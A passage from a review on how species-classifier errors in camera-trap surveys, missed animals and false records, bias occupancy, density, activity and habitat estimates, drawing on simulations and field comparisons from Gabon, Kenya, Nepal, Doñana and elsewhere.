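Removing half of the true records does not change the occupancy estimate, but adding six false ones raises it by a quarter. This is because the model has a parameter for missed records and none for false ones. Most false records fall at empty sites, usually one per site, and a site with a single record looks like one where the species is present but hard to detect. With 55 false records, the estimated detection probability drops from 0.275 to 0.19. False records therefore inflate the occupancy estimate both by making empty sites appear occupied and by raising the estimated number of sites where the species was present but unrecorded.

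The last two rows also help to explain why, in the simulation, a higher detection probability made the error worse when precision was low. At a fixed precision, false records are a fixed proportion of all records, so a survey that detects more animals also produces more false records at empty sites. Higher recall has the same effect, which is why the estimate is slightly worse in the fourth row than in the fifth.

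Longer surveys make it less likely that a species is missed at sites it occupies, but more likely that it is falsely recorded at empty ones. If an empty site has a 2% chance of a false record on each occasion, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or 10%, over five occasions and 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or 33%, over 20. If the species occupied 20 of 100 sites, about 27 of the 80 empty sites would have a false record after 20 occasions, and more than half of the sites with records would be empty.

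A false-alarm rate of 2% per occasion is easy to reach. The badger classifier in the invented example had a rate of 0.1% per image, which comes to about 2% on an occasion with 20 images.

Santoro and colleagues cite this step from images to occasions as another reason precision matters more than recall. If a classifier misses a badger on Monday but labels one correctly on Thursday, that week still counts as a detection. But in a week without badgers, a single false label records a detection, even if the classifier correctly labels every other image as blank. Suppose a classifier correctly labels ten images from one busy week and wrongly labels one image from an empty week. Its precision is 0.91 per image but only 0.50 per occasion.

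The team added errors to whole occasions rather than to images, so this buffering cannot have produced the simulation's result. Because of the buffering, the imbalance in a real survey may be larger than the simulated one, at least where misses are scattered.

For a standard occupancy model, then, high precision with low recall is safer than the reverse. *Linking camera‐trap data to taxonomy* similarly advises researchers to leave doubtful photographs out of an occupancy analysis, but to consider keeping them when the aim is to find new populations of a rare species. However, *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (Haucke, Harrell and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which ignoring classifier errors biased occupancy estimates and others in which the estimates remained reliable.

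The ranking also depends on the model. Some occupancy models include a term for false positives, but none of these were used in the simulation.

### When detection differs between sites

The simulation flipped records at random, so every site had the same expected recall, but real errors can cluster. *Detecting and reducing heterogeneity of error*, a study of sound recordings of six Amazonian bird species, found that a classifier's errors can vary across space without showing up in the usual accuracy measures. In the earlier example, where recall was 0.9 at half the sites and 0.1 at the other half, the estimate fell from 0.60 to 0.39 with no false positives.

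No published simulation seems to have varied a classifier's recall from site to site. The closest simulation varied the camera's detection probability, which enters the model in the same place. In *Empirical evaluation of the spatial scale and detection process*, Kays, Hody and colleagues (2021) simulated 100 cameras running for 20 days, with average daily detection probabilities from 0.05 to 0.50. They drew each camera's probability from a distribution around the average, with a standard deviation of up to 0.1. They generated 500 datasets for each setting and fitted a model that assumed all cameras had the same detection probability.

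When the daily average was 0.3 or more, the occupancy estimates were unbiased and the 95% confidence intervals were reliable. Below 0.3, the differences between cameras biased the estimates, sometimes upwards, and the intervals became less reliable. Grouping the days into five-day occasions helped substantially only when the daily average was above 0.2.

Few species are likely to reach 0.3 per day. The same team had placed 56 cameras ten metres apart in a North Carolina pine forest and reconstructed the paths of passing animals. They estimated that a single camera recorded deer on 15% of days, raccoons on 2.5%, coyotes on 1.8% and grey foxes on 0.5%. A classifier with a recall of 0.6 would reduce the figure for deer to about 9%, assuming one recorded visit on each day that deer appeared. So even a classifier that performs equally well at every camera can do harm indirectly, by lowering detection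 until other differences between cameras start to matter.

The limit of 0.3 also holds only when detection differs modestly between sites, as it did in the simulation. Suppose the camera's daily detection probability is 0.7, and recall is again 0.9 at half the sites and 0.1 at the rest. The average is then 0.35, which is above the limit, but the standard deviation is 0.28, nearly three times the largest that Kays and colleagues tried. After 20 days, a model that assumes equal detection at all sites would estimate occupancy at about 0.53 when the true value is 0.60. Kays and colleagues also describe their results as conservative, because they assigned the differences to sites at random, whereas real differences may follow habitat.

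### Density

Zampetti, Mirante and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an automated protocol for wildlife density estimation using camera-traps*, tested how missed animals affect two methods of estimating density, distance sampling and the random encounter model. They ran 10,000 simulations of 20 cameras over 30 days, then removed some of the animals as a classifier would. The simulated classifier's chance of recognising an animal was between 0.5 and 1 right in front of the camera and fell to between 0.1 and 0.9 at 15 metres. They also made fast animals harder to recognise than slow ones, to imitate motion blur. Misses therefore depended systematically on an animal's distance and speed, but the classifier followed the same rules at every camera.

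The team added no false positives because both methods require someone to look at the labelled images to measure distances, and that person would notice a wrong species. Correcting these errors during measurement leaves low recall as the main classification error.

Density estimates from distance sampling were only 0% to 10% lower than with perfect labels when the classifier recognised nearly all animals close to the camera and its overall recall was above 0.5. A simple count of images would have fallen by up to half. Distance sampling corrects for missed distant animals but assumes that every animal right in front of the camera is detected, so recognition there mattered most.

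The random encounter model's estimates were consistently too low, but the size of the error barely changed until recall fell to around 0.15, when the estimates dropped sharply. Recall had a larger effect in the earlier calculation, where a recall of 0.7 made density 30% too low, because that calculation used recall per event. Zampetti and colleagues measured recall per image, and one correctly labelled image is enough to count an encounter. Missing distant animals also raises the estimate by shrinking the detection zone, and missing fast ones raises it further by lowering the estimated speed.

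The result for the random encounter model is less dependable than the one for distance sampling. The classifier's characteristics explained 77% of the variation in the error for distance sampling but only 16% for random encounters, so a classifier's recall is a poor guide to the error in any one random encounter survey. In the team's field test, the random encounter estimates from a species classifier were too high instead of too low. The simulation also applied the classifier to each image of a passing animal, but real classifiers often miss every image in a burst, which would lose more encounters.

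### Activity patterns

Meliane, Rita and colleagues (2026), in *Nocturnal at Noon?*, simulated 4,000 records of a species, 30% of them false (a precision of 0.70). They measured the overlap between the resulting activity pattern and the true one, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns with no hours in common.

When the false records were spread evenly over the day, the overlap was 0.76 for a species with one peak of activity and 0.92 for species with two or three. Unlike evenly spread misses, evenly spread false records flatten the pattern, because they add detections during the hours when the animal is asleep.

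When the false records of a midday species were concentrated at night, the reported overlap was 0.57. That is too low for data with 30% false records, because the other 70% still follow the true pattern and keep the overlap at about 0.70 or higher. Either the simulated data had more false records than stated or the figure is wrong. Clustering still lowers the overlap, but by less than the drop from 0.76 to 0.57 suggests.

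Meliane and colleagues did not simulate misses, and no other published simulation seems to have done so for activity patterns. A similar limit still applies to misses. If a classifier produces no false positives, the overlap cannot fall below the classifier's overall recall. In the earlier example, 60% of the species' events were at night, and recall was 0.5 at night and 0.9 by day. Overall recall was therefore 0.66, and the overlap is 0.85. If recall at night were 0.1, overall recall would be 0.42 and the overlap 0.54.

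For activity patterns, then, neither type of error is inherently safer. With a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.60, false positives alone could reduce the overlap to 0.95 at worst, and misses alone could reduce it to 0.60. The overlap gets closer to 0.60 as the misses cluster more strongly at certain hours.

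## Field studies that compare estimates from machine labels and expert labels

In a real survey, nobody knows how many sites a species occupies. Researchers therefore analyse the same images twice, once with a classifier's labels and once with expert labels, and treat the expert version as correct. Because the images are the same, any difference between the estimates comes from the labels. The estimates usually agree for common animals that are easy to recognise, but often disagree for rare species and for species that look alike.

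### Species richness

Whytock, Świeżewski and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data*, trained a classifier for Central African forests on 347,120 images and tested it at 227 new camera stations in Gabon. It had 27 labels, including "human" and "blank", and its first choice matched the expert label for 77.6% of the 23,868 test images. The team counted the species at each station from both sets of labels and fitted a straight line to the results:

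| Confidence threshold | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The slope is how many species the classifier's count gains for each extra species in the experts' count. R² measures how closely the stations' counts follow the line, where 1 is a perfect fit. A stricter threshold made the fit slightly closer but lowered the slope, because it removed the only correct records of some species along with the wrong records. Without a threshold, species reported in error probably offset some of the missing species in the classifier's count.

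At a threshold of 0.7, only 3.6% of the remaining images were blank, and the classifier gave about 60% of these blanks an animal or human label. Not all of these labels were wrong; brightening one dark "blank" revealed the red duiker that the classifier had named. In a survey with as many blanks as animals, the same error rate would produce thousands of false records, and many stations would appear to have species that were never there.

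In *Deep learning‐based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues made a similar comparison using 176 cameras in Kenya's Maasai Mara and 148 in and around Bardia National Park in Nepal. They trained four network designs, then retrained one of them with fewer images or with some training labels deliberately made wrong. Throughout, they discarded machine labels that scored below 0.7.

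All four designs gave species counts close to the experts'. The counts became too low when more than 10% of the training labels were wrong, or when the training set was cut to 10% of its original size in Kenya or 25% in Nepal, where it was smaller to begin with. Wrong training labels made the classifier less confident, so more of its labels fell below the threshold and the rarer species dropped out of the counts. The main problem for richness was therefore missed species rather than false ones.

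The conditions were easier than in Gabon. The training and test images came from the same cameras, and people had already drawn a box around every animal. The classifier was therefore never tested on unfamiliar backgrounds, animals that a detector had missed, or stumps that looked like animals.

### Activity patterns

Whytock and colleagues also compared activity estimates from machine and expert labels for leopards, African golden cats, chimpanzees and forest elephants. Above a threshold of 0.7, they found no significant difference for any of the four species. Their test compared only the proportion of the 24-hour day that each species was active, so it would not detect an error that moved eight hours of activity from night to daytime.

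Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues used a stricter measure, the overlap between the two activity curves. The overlap was between 0.8 and 1 for most species, whichever network they used. The curves still overlapped closely when 10% of the training labels were wrong or half the training images were removed. With even poorer training data, the classifiers mainly overestimated daytime activity. Lower recall at night would have this effect, although false labels during the day could also cause it.

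These averages overstate how well the weaker classifiers performed, because the team calculated an overlap only for species with at least 20 machine-labelled records. When a classifier missed nearly all the animals of a species, that species dropped out of the average. Even so, errors in activity patterns were more closely related to the classifier's accuracy than errors in occupancy were, probably because an activity curve needs records from every part of the day.

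### Occupancy in Gabon

For the same four species, Whytock and colleagues divided the survey into five-day occasions and estimated occupancy at each of the 227 stations. They let occupancy vary with elevation and with the distance to rivers, roads and villages. They expected the machine labels to do badly, because a few wrong records can change an occupancy estimate. Three of the four species did well:

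| Species | Precision | Recall | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Forest elephant | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| African golden cat | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Chimpanzee | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The slope and R² compare the occupancy estimates from the two sets of labels, using a threshold of 0.9. Precision and recall are for a threshold of 0.7 and cover only the images that passed it. That threshold discarded about a quarter of all images, so recall over the whole survey was lower than the table's figures. If it discarded the same share of golden cat images, for instance, recall for golden cats was about 0.59 instead of 0.78.

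The classifier's golden cat labels were reliable, but it missed many of the animals. Occupancy estimates based on its labels still followed those based on expert labels fairly well. Recall was higher for chimpanzees, yet the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated.

Whytock and colleagues suggested that the classifier had missed many chimpanzees, citing its low precision for the species. But low precision indicates false chimpanzee records, not missed ones. A second comparison supports their explanation better. When they used expert labels for only the images that passed the threshold, the two sets of estimates matched much more closely, so the discarded images must have caused much of the disagreement.

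The chimpanzee estimates from machine and expert labels also differed when there was no threshold and the classifier labelled every image. Wrong labels, not discarded images, must have caused that difference. The occupancy model estimated nine quantities, and chimpanzees appeared in only about 2% of the images, so a few lost or false records could have changed the results a great deal. Raising the threshold greatly improved the elephant estimates, which suggests that false elephant records had made them less accurate than the extra misses did.

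### A classifier moved to a new area

In *Trade-off between deep learning for species identification and inference*, Gimenez and colleagues studied lynx and their main prey, roe deer and chamois, in the Jura mountains of France. They trained a classifier on images from 18 sites in Jura county and used it to label 18,044 images from 11 sites in Ain county. They had already removed the empty images by hand.

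| Species | Precision, Jura | Recall, Jura | Precision, Ain | Recall, Ain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Roe deer | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Chamois | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

For chamois, the move left precision almost unchanged but reduced recall by nine-tenths. The classifier usually gave the missed chamois another species' name.

The team then fitted an occupancy model for several species at once, which also estimates how often they share a site. With either set of labels, lynx were more likely to be present where both prey species were present. The two sets of labels also gave similar occupancy estimates. The estimate for chamois was slightly higher with the machine labels, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

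This evidence is weaker than it seems because both versions of the analysis used hand-made labels for the 18 Jura sites. Only the labels for the 11 Ain sites, 38% of the total, could differ between versions.

The team also used whole months as survey occasions, which hides many misses because one correct label is enough to count the species as detected that month. If a camera photographs chamois about once a day, and the classifier labels each photo correctly with a probability of 0.08, independently of the others, the chance of at least one correct label is 8% for a day, 44% for a week and 92% for a month. Gimenez and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for daily or weekly occasions, or for models in which occupancy depends on habitat.

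The estimated detection probabilities, including 0.61 for chamois, were the same to three decimal places with machine and expert labels. This is surprising even with monthly occasions, because the classifier correctly labelled only about 62 of the 780 chamois images from Ain. For the detection records to stay the same, those few images would have to cover nearly every month and site in which a chamois appeared. Such even coverage is less likely because real misses tend to cluster.

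### Habitat preferences

Many surveys ask where a species prefers to live, and here the results are more mixed. In Kenya and Nepal, Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues checked whether machine labels showed the same preferences as expert labels. In Kenya they looked at the distance to settlements, dams and other human infrastructure. In Nepal they compared the national park with unprotected land. Expert labels showed a clear preference for these eight species, among others:

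| Species | Training images | Preference on expert labels | Same on machine labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra (Kenya) | 4,424 | Far from infrastructure | Yes |
| Topi (Kenya) | 1,440 | Far from infrastructure | Sometimes |
| Elephant (Kenya) | 549 | Far from infrastructure | Yes |
| Eland (Kenya) | 407 | Far from infrastructure | No |
| Chital (Nepal) | 8,715 | National park | Yes |
| Grey langur (Nepal) | 391 | National park | Yes |
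| Sambar (Nepal) | 265 | National park | Sometimes |
| Nilgai (Nepal) | 185 | Unprotected land | No |

The number of training images explains only part of this. Grey langurs, which are monkeys, had slightly fewer images than eland, but the classifiers recovered the langurs' preference even with 5% of the training data. No other animal in the Nepalese analysis looks much like a langur, whereas an eland is one of several large antelopes in the Mara.

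Machine labels also produced preferences that expert labels did not support. Grant's gazelles appeared to favour sites near infrastructure. Thomson's gazelles, which look similar and had ten times as many training images, also appeared to favour these sites. The classifiers probably confused the two species, so the apparent preference of Grant's gazelles partly reflected that of Thomson's gazelles.

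The results for sambar, a large deer, show why a classifier should not be judged by its final result. Labels from the standard model did not show the sambar's preference for the national park, but labels from some models with much worse training data did. The team found that these worse models were labelling a wider range of other species as sambar, so false positives had produced the correct conclusion by accident.

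*Efficacy of machine learning image classification for automated occupancy-based monitoring* (Lonsinger, Dart and colleagues, 2023) compared seven ways of labelling the same images in a study of black-tailed jackrabbits, kit foxes and pronghorns in Utah. Labels from two independent human reviewers served as the standard. Two of the methods used species classifiers, one ready-made and the other retrained with regional images. Both had high overall accuracy but made enough mistakes with individual species to give wrong occupancy estimates and wrong conclusions about how the animals used the land.

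Accepting only labels with at least 95% confidence did not consistently help either classifier. The estimates were reliable when software only removed the empty images and a person identified the animals in the rest.

Washington State University's *AI cuts wildlife tracking time from months to days* reports a newer, more favourable result from a 2026 study in the *Journal of Applied Ecology*, which ran SpeciesNet without human review. The images came from Washington State, Glacier National Park in Montana and the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala. The researchers used machine labels and expert labels to estimate where each species occurred and which environmental factors influenced its occurrence, and the two sets of results agreed in roughly 85–90% of cases. The differences were in species that are rare or hard to identify. According to The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images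 by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026), the machine labels recovered many of the relationships between species and gradients such as elevation.

This study is the best evidence so far that a general classifier can support occupancy models without local training, though one of its co-authors, Dan Morris of Google, helped to create SpeciesNet. It covered only a small subset of the species that cameras can record. Rates of agreement can also make a classifier look better than it is. In the Kenyan survey, the expert labels showed no clear response to infrastructure for 13 of the 20 species. A classifier that missed too many animals to reveal any response would still have agreed with the experts on those 13 species, or 65% of the total.

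### Volunteers and two classifiers in Doñana

Santoro and colleagues, whose simulation found that false positives do more harm than misses, also ran a field test for *Essential tools but overlooked bias*. It used 51,588 images from 35 cameras in Doñana National Park in south-western Spain. Of these, 30,948 were empty and 13,073 showed deer. There were 1,171 images of wild boar, 998 of red foxes, 439 of rabbits or hares and only 129 of badgers. Nearly all the rest showed people or vehicles. Three mammal experts checked the labels, which the team then compared with labels from three other sources:

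- EfficientNet, a network that the team trained on 390,208 whole images, about 70% of them from Doñana.
- DeepFaune, a ready-made classifier for European animals, which first finds the animal and crops the picture.
- Volunteers on the website Zooniverse, who saw one image at a time.

The classifiers often found more of the animals than the volunteers did, but their labels were less reliable, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. The team reported the differences as odds. The odds for recall are the number of animals found for each one missed, and the odds for precision are the number of correct labels for each wrong one.

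| Animals | Recall odds, EfficientNet ÷ volunteers | Recall odds, DeepFaune ÷ volunteers | Precision odds, volunteers ÷ EfficientNet | Precision odds, volunteers ÷ DeepFaune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badger | 13 | 11 | 19 | 29 |
| Rabbits and hares | 3.3 | 1.4 | 15 | 27 |
| Red fox | 1.0 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 6.5 |

These differences are large. If volunteers found 40% of the badgers (an invented figure), EfficientNet would have found about 90%. If 97% of the volunteers' rabbit and hare labels were correct, only about 55% of DeepFaune's would have been.

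Two labelling rules help explain the reversal because they favour misses over false labels. Volunteers could answer "unrecognisable", an option EfficientNet did not have. Three votes for "empty" were also enough to retire an image from the website, while a species name needed five matching votes.

The classifiers' settings had the opposite effect. The team set DeepFaune's threshold at 0.25, the lowest the software allows. They trained EfficientNet on equal numbers of images for each label, so its training data did not reflect how rare badgers are in Doñana. This kind of training finds more of the rare animals but also produces more false records of them, as with the lynx and deer in the earlier example. With a higher threshold, the classifiers might well have shown the usual pattern of high precision and low recall.

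### Day and night in Doñana

The volunteers' recall was clearly lower at night, when the cameras took black-and-white pictures with an infrared flash. Their odds of finding an animal fell by about 70%. EfficientNet's recall did not change significantly, and DeepFaune's fell, but the drop could be due to chance. At night, the classifiers had higher recall than the volunteers for four of the five kinds of animal.

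The classifiers' precision fell at night, but the volunteers' did not. Most of the drop came from the label "empty", as a larger share of the night images that the classifiers labelled empty contained something. Recall for empty images also fell, so a larger share of the truly empty images received another label. Recall for most individual species did not change significantly.

The team could not compare performance between day and night for badgers or for rabbits and hares, because fewer than 1% of the images of these animals were taken during the day. For these animals, poor performance at night reduces the number of records but can do little to distort the contrast between day and night activity. The risk of distortion is greater for red foxes, which the cameras recorded both by day and at night. Recall for foxes was significantly lower at night, so these labels would underestimate how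 active foxes are after dark.

### Occupancy in Doñana

The team next fitted occupancy models to the first 30 days of each set of labels. The figures below are the middle values of the estimates across the park:

| Animals | Experts | Volunteers | EfficientNet | DeepFaune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Badger | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Rabbits and hares | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

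Every method gave accurate estimates for deer, because deer were almost everywhere and appeared in a quarter of the images. For all four sets of labels, the published estimates for wild boar are identical to those for red foxes, although the two species had different best-fitting models. The estimates for at least one of the species are probably a copying error, so neither species' estimates are safe to use. The team's maps for these two species show that both classifiers overestimated occupancy where it was low and underestimated it where it was high, which made the animals look more evenly spread than they were.

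The overestimates for rabbits and hares are what the simulation would predict. Only 439 of the 51,588 images showed a rabbit or hare. If a classifier mislabeled 1% of the other images as "rabbit or hare", it would produce about 510 false records, more than the real ones. Because rabbits and hares used few of the sites, many of those false records would come from sites that had none.

The classifiers' occupancy estimates for badgers were too low, even though the classifiers found more badgers than the volunteers did and also produced more false badger records, which should have made the estimates too high. One possible reason is that the false records were mostly from sites that did have badgers, which would make badgers seem easier to detect than they were.

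False positives can lower an occupancy estimate as well as raise it. In an invented example, 18 of 35 sites have badger records over three occasions. If the detection probability is 0.3, badgers go unrecorded at 34% of the sites they use, and the model estimates occupancy at 0.78. If extra false records at the same 18 sites raise the apparent detection probability to 0.6, it appears that almost no occupied sites were missed, and the estimate falls to 0.55. The actual data included only 129 images of badgers, so chance may also have affected the result.

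The volunteers had the lowest recall for badgers and for rabbits and hares, yet their labels gave the closest occupancy estimates for both groups. This supports the simulation's finding that misses distort an occupancy model's estimates less than false records do. But this was only one survey with 35 cameras, and for badgers the volunteers' estimate was only slightly closer than DeepFaune's.

### Density

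Zampetti and colleagues compared density estimates from machine and manual labels, using 20 cameras in a wooded reserve of about 130 hectares in central Italy. The classifier on Wildlife Insights had a recall of 0.75 for red foxes, 0.56 for roe deer and 0.15 for badgers. Even so, distance sampling with the classifier's labels gave density estimates that did not differ significantly from those based on manual labels. Random encounter estimates from the classifier's labels were too high, and their error ranges barely overlapped with those of the manual estimates.

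The team also tested the effect of the detector separately by leaving out the animals that MegaDetector had missed. Both density methods then gave results very close to those from manual labels, so the problem with the random encounter model came mainly from the species classifier.

The comparison for badgers had so little data that it could easily fail to detect a large error. Density estimates from 20 cameras are uncertain even with perfect labels, and the classifier made them more uncertain by missing 85% of the badger images.

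Henrich, Fiderer and colleagues (2025), in *Camera traps and deep learning enable efficient large-scale density estimation of wildlife*, made a much larger comparison, with 895,019 photographs from ten protected areas across Germany. They used DeepFaune, which had an overall accuracy of 90%, and estimated density by distance sampling. With two exceptions, the density estimates from manual and machine labels did not clearly differ for any species and season with at least 20 independent observations per area.

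On average, density estimates from machine labels were 0.005 animals per square kilometre lower than those from expert labels, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.205 lower to 0.196 higher. An error of 0.2 would be trivial for a species with ten animals per square kilometre, but it could double the estimate for a predator with 0.2 per square kilometre or reduce it to zero. Overestimates for some species can also cancel out underestimates for others in the average.

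Better classification generally went with density estimates closer to those from expert labels, but Henrich and colleagues found that misses and false positives affected the estimates in complex ways. Both kinds of error can change the number of observations and the distances the software uses to estimate detection. The team concluded that recall and precision alone cannot show whether a density estimate is reliable, and that checking it properly requires running the whole analysis on the labels.

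### How much error an estimate can tolerate

The experiment in Kenya and Nepal is the clearest test of how much label error is acceptable, and it supports a limit of about 10%. Most estimates stayed close to the experts' when up to 10% of the training labels were wrong. Above 10%, species counts were too low, activity curves became less accurate and some species dropped out of the analysis.

This limit applies to the labels used to train a classifier, not to the labels it produces. A network can learn to recognise a zebra from nine correctly labelled pictures and one mislabelled one, because the correctly labelled pictures have more in common. An occupancy model does not discount wrong labels in this way. In the earlier calculation for a species that used a fifth of the sites, a precision of 0.9 raised the occupancy estimate by a quarter.

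The tolerance also depends on how the wrong labels are distributed. *Deep learning‐based ecological analysis of camera trap images* spread them evenly across all species, but noted that real mistakes would probably be concentrated in certain species or in night images. Networks tolerate concentrated errors less well. If ten per cent of all labels in a training set are wrong, half the labels for one rare antelope could be wrong.

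Percentage bias in occupancy has no fixed upper limit, and it makes errors for rare species look larger. The largest error in the Doñana estimates came from DeepFaune, whose estimate for rabbits and hares was 221% too high. An error that large was impossible for deer, because their true occupancy was 0.98 and an estimate cannot exceed 1. The estimate for badgers, whose true occupancy was 0.76, could have been at most 31% too high. If a species uses 2% of the sites and false records make it appear to use 20%, the estimate is 900% too high.

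### Why the results differ

Local training data helps but does not guarantee good estimates. The classifier used in Gabon was trained on images from other Central African forests, where researchers usually fix cameras at a similar height beside animal trails, so images from the new stations resembled its training images. But regional training did not prevent wrong estimates in Utah, nor did local training in Doñana, where most of EfficientNet's training images were taken.

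Rare species get the worst estimates from machine labels when they also resemble common species. Leopards and chimpanzees each made up 2.2% of the images that passed the 0.7 threshold in Gabon, yet leopards had the best occupancy estimates of the four species and chimpanzees the worst. A leopard's spotted coat is distinctive, while a chimpanzee can look like a gorilla or another dark animal in poor light. The people who labeled the training data had also sometimes confused chimpanzees with gorillas.

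The studies also define agreement differently. Whytock and colleagues compared estimates station by station, which is a demanding test. Gimenez and colleagues checked whether confidence intervals overlapped, which is a much easier test to pass. Each interval mainly describes how much an estimate might change if the researchers had sampled other sites or months. Both sets of labels come from the same sites and months, so their estimates share that uncertainty, and the labels can cause a real difference between the estimates even when the intervals overlap. With few cameras, the intervals are wide, and estimates from almost any classifier will seem to agree with those from expert labels.

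Few of these comparisons separate the effect of misses from that of false positives. A classifier normally makes both kinds of error, and the final estimate reflects only their combined effect. The analysis of retained images in Gabon and the test of MegaDetector in Italy come closest to separating the two effects.

Researchers could run a fuller test without new fieldwork. They could start with the expert labels, delete only the records that the classifier missed and estimate occupancy again. They could then restore those records, add only the classifier's false detections and repeat the analysis. For the chimpanzees in Gabon, this would show how much of the error came from missed chimpanzees and how much from other animals labelled as chimpanzees.

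## Surveys in which people review part of the images

Few projects use machine labels unchecked. In Alsini's review, projects most often adopted automation in workflows where staff or volunteers still looked at some of the images. Cowans and colleagues (2026) built wildtag.ai, a free desktop program, for this kind of workflow, so that teams can divide up a model's labels for checking and then export the verified data. The number of missed animals a project recovers depends on which images people review.

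In the invented badger survey, the system correctly labelled 124 of the 200 badger images. It labelled another 40 blank, 26 "mammal" and 10 as other species. If people recognise every badger they see, the options are:

| Images that people review | Misses recovered (of 76) | Recall afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Those labelled "badger" | 0 | 0.62 |
| Those labelled "badger" or "mammal" | 26 | 0.75 |
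| All except those labelled blank | 36 | 0.80 |
| All | 76 | 1.00 |

Checking only the badger labels removes the six false ones but recovers no badgers.

### Filtering out blanks

The third row of the table is blank filtering, in which a detector removes the images that seem empty and people identify the animals in the rest. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* reports that an early version of MegaDetector let reviewers skip about 80% of 4.8 million images from Idaho.

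Martin and DeWitt could count the images their filters wrongly removed, because staff in Ontario had already labelled all 193,226 test images from ten cameras. The first filter removed only images in which MegaDetector found nothing at its lowest threshold, 0.005. It removed 38% of the images, including 179 of the 12,530 that showed a target animal or a person. The second filter used a threshold of 0.67 but kept every image taken within 15 minutes of a detection. It removed 83% of the images, including only 104 (0.8%) of those that showed a target animal or a person.

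Martin and DeWitt estimate that the filter would have cut the reviewing time from 80 hours to 14. Reviewing 17% of the images would therefore take 17% of the time, which suggests they assumed that an empty image takes as long to review as one with an animal. Empty images are probably quicker to review, so the real saving may be smaller.

The results varied greatly between cameras:

| Camera | Images | Share removed | Occupied images lost |
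|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp Creek Road | 25,542 | 96% | 3 of 130 (2.3%) |
| Cow River | 44,659 | 77% | 3 of 5,947 (0.1%) |
| Barrett | 1,674 | 9% | 56 of 1,231 (4.5%) |
| Lawgrave Lake | 624 | 2% | 0 of 557 (0%) |

At Barrett, the filter removed 147 images, 56 of which showed an animal. All the lost images of white-tailed deer and fishers (large relatives of the marten) came from this camera. The overall loss of 0.8% doesn't show this kind of clustering, which biases occupancy estimates.

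Most of these losses were avoidable. At five of the ten cameras, including Barrett, the filter removed no more than 11% of the images. These cameras account for 78 of the 104 losses but only 577 of the 160,395 removed images. If staff had reviewed every image from them, they would have recovered three-quarters of the lost images by checking less than 0.4% of the removed ones. A project can identify such cameras without expert labels, since it knows how many images the filter removes from each camera. The benefit may be smaller elsewhere, because Martin and DeWitt had added Barrett and two other cameras specifically to get more images of moose and members of the weasel family.

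Blank filtering also kept the occupancy estimates reliable in the Utah study by Lonsinger and colleagues, and it cut the review effort by 97.7%. The survey had 388,108 images, so if effort is proportional to the number of images, the reviewer had about 9,000 to check. The filter was judged against a human review of the full set, so the comparison reflected any animals it missed.

A filter that saves a lot of work can still miss many animals. In the Everglades, MegaDetector removed 94.5% of the blank images but missed most of the snakes. A more careful approach is to discard an image only when several models agree that it is empty. Alsini describes a reserve that automated four-fifths of its labelling under such a rule. If two models each missed 10% of the animals independently, both would miss the same animal only 1% of the time. In practice, they are likely to miss many of the same small,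 distant or half-hidden animals, so the benefit would be smaller.

### Misses among images that nobody opens

Most projects have no expert labels for the images they discard. Stewart, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Multi‐Species Impacts of Invasive Opuntia Cacti on Mammal Habitat Use*, studied how prickly pear cacti affect 12 kinds of mammal in Laikipia, Kenya. They used MegaDetector version 4.1 to find animals in 1,726,954 camera images and kept the images that scored at least 0.98. They also checked by hand the images that might show people or vehicles, and kept those with only animals. This left 186,861 images for volunteers on Zooniverse, and at least 12 people classified each one.

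The volunteers' reported sensitivity, or recall, was at least 0.973 for every species, and their specificity was at least 0.998. These figures come from 26,952 images that both the volunteers and an expert had classified. The volunteers saw only images that had passed the filter, so the figures measure how well they identified the animals in those images and do not cover animals in the roughly 1.54 million discarded images.

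Recall for the whole process is the share of animal images that the filter kept, multiplied by the volunteers' recall. If the filter had kept 80% of a species' images (an invented figure), a volunteer recall of 0.973 would give an overall recall of 0.78. The filter discarded so many images that even a low rate of misses among them would matter. The volunteers' agreed labels identified a species in 151,622 images. If 1% of the discarded images also showed one of these animals, the filter would have missed 15,400 animal images, and its recall would be about 0.91. At 5%, its recall would be about 0.66.

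A threshold of 0.98 is very strict, but scores from different versions of MegaDetector are not directly comparable. Alsini cites a Bavarian study in which version 4.1 was 96% accurate for animals at a threshold of 0.95. The loss in Kenya may therefore have been modest, but the published accuracy figures are not enough to confirm this.

The main risk for this study is that the filter missed more animals where the cactus was dense, since thick stands can hide part of an animal. The occupancy model allowed detection to vary with temperature and camera type, but the published description does not mention cactus cover as an influence on detection. Extra misses in dense cactus could therefore look like animals avoiding it. They could not easily explain the results for baboons and elephants, which used sites with more cactus more often, and would instead make that effect look weaker than it was.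 Checking a few thousand discarded images from sites with dense and sparse cactus would show whether recall differed between them.

### Confirming one record per species, site and week

In an occupancy model with weekly occasions, a second image of the same species from the same site and week adds nothing to the estimate. *Which camera-trap images to review?* (Tabak, 2026) presents a review procedure based on this fact and tests it on four fully labelled surveys from the USA, South Africa and Malawi.

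The study measures error as the average absolute difference between an occupancy estimate and the one from a full review. With SpeciesNet's labels alone, the error was 0.06 to 0.12 where the model generally recognized the local animals, although it missed Canada lynx and nyala (an African antelope). In Malawi, the error was 0.24.

Tabak then simulated five ways of choosing which capture events people should review:

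- at random
- only events with animals
- spread across the cameras
- those with the least certain labels first
- those that would confirm a record the occupancy model counts

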